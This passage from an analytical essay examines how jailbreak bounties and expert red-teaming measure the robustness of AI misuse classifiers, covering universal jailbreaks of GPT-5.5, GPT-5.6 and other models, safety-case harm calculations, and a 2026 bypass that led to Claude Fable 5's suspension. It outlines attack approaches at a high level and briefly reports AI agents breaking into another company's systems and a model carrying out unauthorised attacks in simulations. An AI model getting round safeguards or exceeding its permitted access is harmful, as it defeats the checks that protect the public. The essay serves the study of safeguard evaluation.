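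A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is a serious problem for classifiers, because developers usually repair them by retraining, which can change the score for any text. Replaying old attacks shows that the known holes are closed, but it doesn't search for new ones. Even moving an unchanged design to a new model restarts part of the process. The final system's linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so guarding a different model requires training a new probe.

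Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the original paper's basic message still held almost two decades later. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the limit was now whether the program that judges the test results could be trusted. Automated red-teaming has the same problem. A developer can easily generate millions of attacks, but a language model has to grade the answers, and people have already fooled such graders. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all systems, since what testing can support depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

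### Harm as a chain of steps

Sharma and colleagues also use their results to estimate how much harm the classifiers prevent. They use the model described earlier, in which an attacker must complete every step of a long process. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

Suppose an attacker needs usable answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if a method that works on one step works on all of them, and the attacker has a 60% chance of having such a method, the chance of getting all ten is 60%. The average success rate per step is the same in both cases, but the attacker is about 100 times as likely to get all ten answers in the second.

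The attacker succeeds more easily in the published model than in the simplified case, because even a half-detailed answer can be enough to complete a step. The table uses the published model's percentages and compares that model with a version in which the attacker's method sets the level of detail once for the whole process.

| | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 60% | 7.7% |
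| Classifiers, detail drawn separately at each step | 7% | 0.0002% |
| Classifiers, detail drawn once for the whole process | 36% | 4.6% |

Over fifty steps, the classifiers reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of tens of thousands under the published assumption of independence, but by a factor of 1.7 under the other assumption. Both calculations use the same red-teaming data, so nearly all of the calculated protection comes from assuming independence.

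Flight software engineers hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, worked through an example in which each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that voting fails during an hour of operation is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. In experiments, separately written programs did fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Layered classifiers call for the same caution. If two classifiers each miss one attack in 100 and their misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if they share a blind spot, as many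 as one in 100 could.

Neither version of the step model fits the bounty data well. Some of the ten questions were much harder to get answered than others, so an attacker is likely to get stuck at particular steps. This could help the defender if those steps are essential and the information is hard to find elsewhere. If the attacker can get it from a textbook or a colleague, the classifiers provide very little protection even where they perform best.

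Real attackers can also try again, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker can tell when a step has failed and gets one more independent attempt at it, the chance of finishing all ten steps rises to 58% under the published assumptions about the classifiers, compared with 98% for a model without safeguards. The classifiers then reduce the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of 1.7 instead of 8. Many novices would not notice a failed step until much later, so this calculation probably overstates how much retries help.

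Sharma and colleagues argue that their model's figure for how often a real attacker would get a fully detailed answer is too high, because it comes from their best participant. They are probably right, but a lower figure would not fix the independence assumption, which produces the factor of tens of thousands.

### A lower bound on effort

A failed search can put a lower bound on the average effort needed to find a jailbreak. If people work for *H* hours at a constant chance of success per hour and find nothing, then by the rule of three, a success takes at least *H*/3 hours on average, with 95% confidence. For the first programme, the lower bound is about 1,570 hours per universal jailbreak, or about 1,080 if the true effort was at the bottom of Anthropic's interval. For the final system in 2026, it is about 580 hours, which is more than three months of full-time work for one person.

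The rate of one success per 580 hours is an average over a whole group, and some people will be much quicker. At that rate, someone who works for 100 hours has a 16% chance of succeeding. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system needed only about 30 hours.

The bound holds for people with these participants' skills, motives and tools, working on these questions against this version of the classifiers. Changing any of these could raise or lower it. Better tools are the most obvious threat, because they let one person do the work of many, and the experts who broke the first cascade relied partly on automation.

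Defenders can accept all of this and reply that they never promised more. Sharma and colleagues propose combining classifiers with monitoring and rapid fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. On this view, the classifier is meant to make misuse slow, difficult and easy to notice. Most people who might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon are not expert red-teamers, and many would give up long before 580 hours. Bounty participants could also trigger the classifiers hundreds of times without consequences, whereas an ordinary user who did so might lose their account.

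The 2026 counts suggest that limiting attempts could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. At the top of the final system's interval, 0.028 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, an attacker has about a 3% chance of finding a high-risk vulnerability if they lose access after 1,000 queries, and a 94% chance if they lose it after 100,000. The calculation again assumes a constant rate, and a determined attacker can open new accounts, but the gap is so large that even imperfect enforcement would probably help.

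I think this reply is right about the goal, but it changes what the developer has to show. An effort bound becomes a safety claim only when someone decides how much effort is enough, and against which attackers. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when evidence can't establish the required level of reliability, people should openly treat the decision as a judgment about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

 

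The effort also falls mainly on whoever finds the jailbreak. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it. If a universal jailbreak circulates, 580 hours of protection only delays the first success, and after that the outcome depends on how quickly the developer responds.

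## Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounties and after release

Having other people attack the same system can show whether a bounty missed any universal jailbreaks. Outside experts attacked Anthropic's first cascade with automated tools and found universal jailbreaks that the bounty had missed.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, which doesn't name the experts or say how many hours they spent. In the paper's acknowledgements, they thank the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the classifiers. Any of the three could have found the jailbreak. The cascade guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the experts must have broken it after Opus 4's release in May 2025 and before the paper appeared in January 2026.

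A rough calculation shows how misleading the bounty could have been. People who attacked the final system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, the 569,000 queries in the cascade's bounty would take about 5,000 hours. By the rule of three, finding a universal jailbreak should take at least 1,660 hours on average, which is most of a working year for one person. The experts found more than one, and it seems unlikely that each took that long.

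Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system found outside the bounties. This is more reassuring if the same experts attacked that system as hard as they had attacked the cascade.

### UK AISI's record

UK AISI tests safeguards by attacking them, usually with the developer's cooperation. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Several of the attacks that bounties count as successes would probably not meet this standard.

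The systems included some that companies were also testing through bounties. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, says the team found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the biology work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak.

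The time needed to break different systems suggests that classifiers help even if every system can be broken. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and attacked both with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The two times measure somewhat different work. The expert found and applied an already public weakness to break the first system, but had to invent a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time the original discoverer spent, and part of the 40-fold difference reflects the extra work of devising a new attack. If somebody published the seven-hour attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

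Davies calls attack time a rough metric. UK AISI also cautions that this comparison counted how often the models complied, which doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers. It expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Seven hours is still short compared with the bounties. The four attacks that got every question answered against Anthropic's older design took participants an average of 27 hours, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The comparison is loose because UK AISI doesn't name the systems it timed, but full-time specialists may well work several times faster than the average successful bounty participant.

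#### Strong on biology, weaker elsewhere

The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

UK AISI attributes these gaps mainly to where companies have spent effort. A developer may add a monitoring model for only one kind of misuse and rely on trained refusals for the rest. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to guard, because the developer can block them strictly without annoying many people. Coverage was uneven even within one subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

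More capable models were not much more resistant to attack. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that models' scores on GPQA, a hard science test, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be harder to protect if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

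The best-documented finds of 2026 concern cyberattacks, which the biology bounties don't cover. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those that had the model carry out a task over many steps. An expert developed it in six hours, according to OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's safety testing.

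OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the copy OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found in its other external cyber tests, though this result covers only known attacks.

GPT-5.5 did better on biology. Persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but the classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its biology bounty on the model a few days after the system card appeared. Even if nobody won, the result would not be evidence about the cyber safeguards, where the known weakness was.

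#### Heavier testing, similar result

OpenAI tested the next model family much more intensively. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used computing power equivalent to running a single Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch.

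The best attack from the automated search barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none.

UK AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model do long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. They also seemed to preserve its performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects more red-teaming to find similar ones.

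OpenAI most wants to block jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task, because it expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

The 0% figure is compatible with UK AISI's repeated success because it covers only one attack, tested after OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in response to it. UK AISI made fresh searches for attacks as OpenAI kept improving the system, and those results are much more useful for predicting what the next skilled team will find. OpenAI says there were "several" rounds but doesn't give a number. If there were three, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to an unbroken run of successes would give an 80% chance that a fourth would also succeed.

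The cyber safeguards may be weaker than the biology ones. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples. Much legitimate security work looks like an attack until one knows who is doing it and on whose computers, so a strict filter would block many defenders.

#### How much the testers' access helped

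UK AISI had access that ordinary attackers don't. For GPT-5.6, it had the exact wording of the safety policy, the written reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For the biology tests in 2025, OpenAI also gave the institute unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models, and switched off some protections so the team could attack the others separately.

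An attacker without this access would probably need much longer than six hours. How much longer is unclear, because nobody has published times for the same team attacking the same system with and without the access. But outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is available, while pre-launch testers have a deadline.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says it resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI built and scored the test itself. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions external jailbreak testing of Astra but gives no results.

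No title in the red team's list of posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, announces a universal jailbreak of Astra. UK AISI did publish a post in September about attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation. The list is weak evidence either way, since it also has no separate post for the GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, which became public through OpenAI's system cards.

### The same attacks on four models

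UK AISI rarely names the systems in its comparisons. FAR.AI does, and in July 2026 it published a test of four released models under identical conditions. Its staff divided known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives these figures:

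| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that works in every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

Breaking the most resistant models cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the least resistant. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some used only components that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes. All four models faced the same attacks, so most of the difference must come from their safeguards. This is probably the best public evidence that investing in classifiers and other defences makes known kinds of attack much harder.

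FAR.AI's $14,000 figure measures the cost of recombining known techniques by machine, and a skilled person who invents a new technique may not need to spend that much. Only weeks before FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI was finding them in GPT-5.6 within hours. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had addressed the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test and UK AISI had far better access.

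UK AISI pays most of its staff up to about $195,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is about $100 an hour, so the six hours that an expert spent on GPT-5.5 would cost about $600. This estimate leaves out the years it took to acquire the skill, the value of the inside access and any computing costs, and it concerns an older model. Still, a few hours of expert work can cost much less than a large automated search. FAR.AI warns that its main figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

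Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, said that the results should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. FAR.AI agrees that the test was incomplete, since it covered a representative set of attacks and left some out. But more testing would not invalidate the jailbreaks it found. Shah's objection is stronger if it concerns harm. Success on three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain shows that a method works broadly, but a developer can reasonably ask how much the answers would have helped someone carry out an attack.

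FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails against one model can try another. A bounty on Claude measures only how hard Claude is to misuse. If a similarly capable model costs $58 to break, a stronger classifier on Claude may do little to stop an attacker who is willing to use either model. The classifier helps more when the model it guards can do something dangerous that the others can't.

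### Which assumption each find broke

A developer who relies on a clean test assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers in their skill, tools and time, ask about the same subjects, and face the same parts of the system. The finds challenge different assumptions on this list:

| Find | Timing | Reported effort | Assumptions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cascade, weapons questions | After Claude Opus 4's release, by January 2026 | Substantial, hours not published | Skill, tools, possibly time |
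| Second of UK AISI's two timed systems, biology | 2024 or 2025, not dated against release | Over 7 hours | Skill |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | Before release in April 2026 | 6 hours | Skill, subject, access to the system |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Every round before release in July 2026 | Often hours | Skill, access to the system |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, several subjects | After release, by July 2026 | $58 and under $300 | Tools, choice of model |

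**More time** would probably help a bounty less than attracting people like those who found these jailbreaks. Bounties run for weeks or months, while most of UK AISI's published finds took a few hours. Extra time probably helped in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 and may have helped against the first cascade. In the other cases, the same people would presumably have succeeded within the length of an ordinary bounty.

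The assumption about **subject** is the easiest to check. A developer that has tested its safeguards only on biology knows it has not tested them on cyber, and it can write more questions. But people who read a headline about robust safeguards may not notice the limit. Davies describes cases where a system card makes a model look hard to break, and people then quickly post examples of harmful answers on social media, on subjects the stronger safeguards never covered.

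A shortage of **skill** is harder to fix. A company can pay specialists, but few people have this expertise, and some of the best are employed by a government institute that doesn't enter bounties for prize money. OpenAI uses the same outside organisations for many launches so that they can build on what they learned from earlier models. That should make each test more demanding, although these testers may also return to the kinds of weakness they already know.

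The assumption about **tools** is the most likely to fail later, because a campaign can't include tools that nobody has built yet. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues later tested. It generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's classifiers. Any bounty that ended before then had tested defenses only against older methods. Davies expects new attacks to keep appearing, since his team has developed more sophisticated ones each time defenders have made progress.

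**Access** can make a test harder or easier than a real attack. UK AISI could see the policy and the monitors, which gave it an advantage over real attackers. The opposite problem arises when testers attack a version that differs from the public one, as with the misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are an extreme case. An attacker can switch off the classifier and, for little money, remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. By testing such a model with its classifier attached, testers learn almost nothing about what a determined attacker could do.

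Most of these jailbreaks challenge several assumptions at once, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed. Developers could find out by changing one condition at a time, such as by giving bounty participants the same access as UK AISI, or by asking UK AISI's staff to attack a released product through an ordinary account. If access explains most of UK AISI's speed, the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would be much less worrying.

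### The finds nobody reports

Defenders can point out that most of these jailbreaks came from experts working with the developers. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their public release and reported what it found so that OpenAI could fix the flaws. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". On this view, the jailbreaks show that the process works, with the bounty as one stage and expert testing as another.

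This is a good argument for several kinds of test. It also fits UK AISI's hope that safeguards can delay easy, widespread misuse while governments and defenders prepare. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours instead of 10 minutes contributes to that delay. The argument gives less support to relying only on a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak, since the later stage would be unnecessary if the bounty had found everything.

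The public record also contains only jailbreaks that someone chose to disclose, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, mentions research at Cambridge which found that the militant group Boko Haram has used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells have trained one another in jailbreaking. This second-hand account suggests that dangerous people share methods without telling developers, but it doesn't establish that anyone in the group has a universal jailbreak or has beaten a strong classifier.

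The record is also incomplete because friendly experts don't publish all their findings. The New York Times reports that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Individual researchers, however, often announce their successes immediately. Several such claims circulated in June and July 2026, but they can't count as universal jailbreaks without confirmation from a developer or an independent tester. A screenshot of one harmful answer may show a narrow jailbreak, an answer of no practical use, or an answer on a subject the classifier was never meant to cover.

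Developers could estimate how many weaknesses remain unknown by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a bounty finds *a* distinct weaknesses, a separate team finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same. If the two searches are independent and all weaknesses are equally easy to find, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{a \cdot b}{m}$$

If the bounty finds six weaknesses and the other team finds five, with two in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found nine, so about six remain. Real attackers learn from the same papers and find the easy weaknesses first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, a very small overlap would be a sign that both searches had found only a small share of the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI receive the reports needed for this calculation, and they could publish the three counts without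 revealing how the attacks worked.

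## How test results lead to releasing, withdrawing or restoring a model

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a developer who waited for an unbreakable model would probably never release one. The developer can instead try to show that undiscovered jailbreaks would do acceptably little harm. This requires estimating how hard the safeguards are to break, how many people will try, how quickly the developer would notice and fix a jailbreak, and how much damage attackers could do in the meantime.

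Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help with a given harm. Once the model has the skill, the developer has to base the argument on safeguards instead, and jailbreak tests start to matter to the release decision.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

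*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind of case for an imaginary developer, who wants to show that the expected harm from one kind of misuse of an assistant stays below a threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. The attackers have little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

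Experts first write a set of requests that a malicious user would plausibly make. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many each red teamer has got answered after a given amount of work. Bans would interrupt this testing, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when they would have been banned, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded work. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

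This produces an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. The developer then calculates the expected harm per year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are prepared to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by slowing people down:

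$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

*Q* is the number of requests a person makes per day to an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards would add 20 days to 30 days of work, a person has the same chance after 50 days with the guarded model as after 30 days with the unguarded one.

In an example with invented numbers, one set of safeguards has a universal jailbreak that takes two months to find and then works on every request. Another has only narrow jailbreaks, and getting each week of useful help takes two more weeks of evasion. People who run out of time before they find the universal jailbreak have the same chance of succeeding as they would without the assistant.

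| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Unguarded | Universal jailbreak | Narrow jailbreaks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Three months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Twelve months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

With ten attempts a year, the first set of safeguards allows about 0.15 more successful attacks per year than there would be without the assistant, and the second allows about 0.05 more. The two work equally well against an attacker who has three months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the most patient tenth of attackers. No bounty can measure how many people would persist for a year, so the developer has to ask experts, who are largely guessing.

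The table also assumes that every attacker has to find the jailbreak alone. If somebody publishes it, *E*(*r*) drops to almost nothing and the success rate climbs towards the unguarded 4.1%. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example settings, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a misuse attempt can take months. A developer who always fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month would therefore act in time. The developer in their example also keeps testing after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

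The one-month and three-month figures are both illustrative. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave that case, which probably includes some cyberattacks, as an open problem.

They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say it rests on assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One assumption is that an assistant affects risk only by saving time, which ignores the novice who believes a wrong answer. The calculation is still useful because, unlike a headline about red-teaming hours, it requires the developer to state the number of attackers and their patience, which critics can then dispute.

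The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a looser procedure that doesn't require a numerical model. Developers should state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough. The institute also wants third parties to gather or review some of the evidence. Stating the requirement first is probably the most valuable step, because otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether a jailbreak counts as a failure.

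### What the companies' own rules require

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2025, the company could release a model that had crossed a danger threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place. For models that might help with weapons, those safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic interpreted this as finding the most likely ways that AI could help individuals obtain and use such weapons, and putting "significant obstacles" in the way. It expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

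Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of these reports. Quantifying risk requires something like the calculation above, with red-teaming results as one input.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers how the company will confirm internally and show externally that its safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. They must be ready before release for a model with High capability, and during development for one with Critical capability. The Decoder reported that an internal advisory group judges the safeguards, but management makes the final decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI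 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. The rewrite followed an incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems, so it may focus mainly on controlling models rather than stopping misuse.

The words "robust", "significant" and "sufficiently" leave room for judgement. A company can run a long campaign, find several partial jailbreaks and honestly conclude that it has met its own standard, while an outsider with the same results concludes that it hasn't, as the US government did in June 2026.

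### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built two products on one model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under the Project Glasswing programme. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was for the public. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a safe public release depended heavily on Fable 5's safeguards.

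In a post after the episode, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems as a test, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
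| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests and block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow, with some false alarms |

The blocked requests in the bottom two groups make up the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores a request for an exploit at 0.90, and a disguise lowers the score to 0.55. The disguised request would get past a threshold of 0.70 but not one of 0.40. The lower threshold would also block a student's harmless question that scores 0.50. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch it blocked almost everything in biology, and the company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

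A wide margin helps most against disguises that lower a request's score slightly, and less against requests that look entirely ordinary. But it also lets users "jailbreak" every harmless request inside the margin, so widening it will lead people to report more bypasses, most of them trivial.

Anthropic expected some attacks to get through, so it relied on several layers of safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. A plan it published in 2024 had four layers: access controls, classifiers that work during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and repairing new jailbreaks. For Fable 5, Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so that investigators could study the conversations used in attacks. The company admits that this policy hurt it with customers, some of whom would want nothing stored. The aim of the safeguards was to make jailbreaks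 either narrow or very hard to find, and to shut down successful ones quickly.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. This is better evidence than a bounty alone, because the testers included UK AISI, which had beaten many other systems. However, a failed search can only put a lower bound on the effort an attack needs. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

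### The bypass and the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, it received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

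The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider that offers Anthropic's models. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

The government does not seem to have published its reasons. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to Ma's questions for *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026). Amazon told Ma that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share those discussions. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026)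 cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials shortly after the researchers' work.

The case for the government's action therefore has to be inferred from the circumstances. Anthropic itself described the model behind Fable 5 as exceptionally good at attacking software, and outsiders got around the safeguards within three days of release. An official who knew that cyberattacks can happen quickly, and couldn't yet tell whether the method would work on more dangerous tasks, might reasonably have wanted to stop access before investigating. The exploit code strengthens this argument, since Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

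Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and said on 12 June that they were already known. By the end of the month it had checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." In her view, the researchers had used the model for work that defenders need.

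The comparison with weaker models is a strong argument that those particular outputs added little risk, because an attacker could have got them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could make the model do. Showing that a bypass is narrow requires trying it on harder targets, such as flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its public account includes no results from such a test.

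Anthropic and the government also applied different standards. Anthropic had tested for universal jailbreaks and had said in advance that narrow ones would exist, so the Amazon report didn't contradict its test results. The government apparently treated one bypass as reason enough to restrict the model. Anthropic replied that such a rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments", and red-teaming results support this, since testers find narrow jailbreaks in practically everything they test. But a company that expects narrow jailbreaks still has to explain which of them would be bad enough to justify withdrawing a model, and nobody had agreed on that before the release.

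Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers might respond by keeping more future models in-house and being less willing to talk to the government about vulnerabilities. If that happened, the government would lose some of the information it needs to judge the next release.

### What the 99% repair covers

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, likely because the attack consisted of asking a model to fix code.

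The figure covers one known technique, which the classifier's developers knew to look for when they trained it. It doesn't give the chance of stopping a different one. If each attempt with the known technique had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are probably not independent, monitoring might catch a person who kept trying, and Anthropic says the few answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

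On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier was probably not the main reason it was safe to restore the model. Officials also had a better idea of how little the bypass unlocked from the review of the Amazon report.

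At the same time, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, telling officials about significant jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may make a repeat less likely, because officials who have tested a safeguard themselves can interpret a report of a bypass more quickly.

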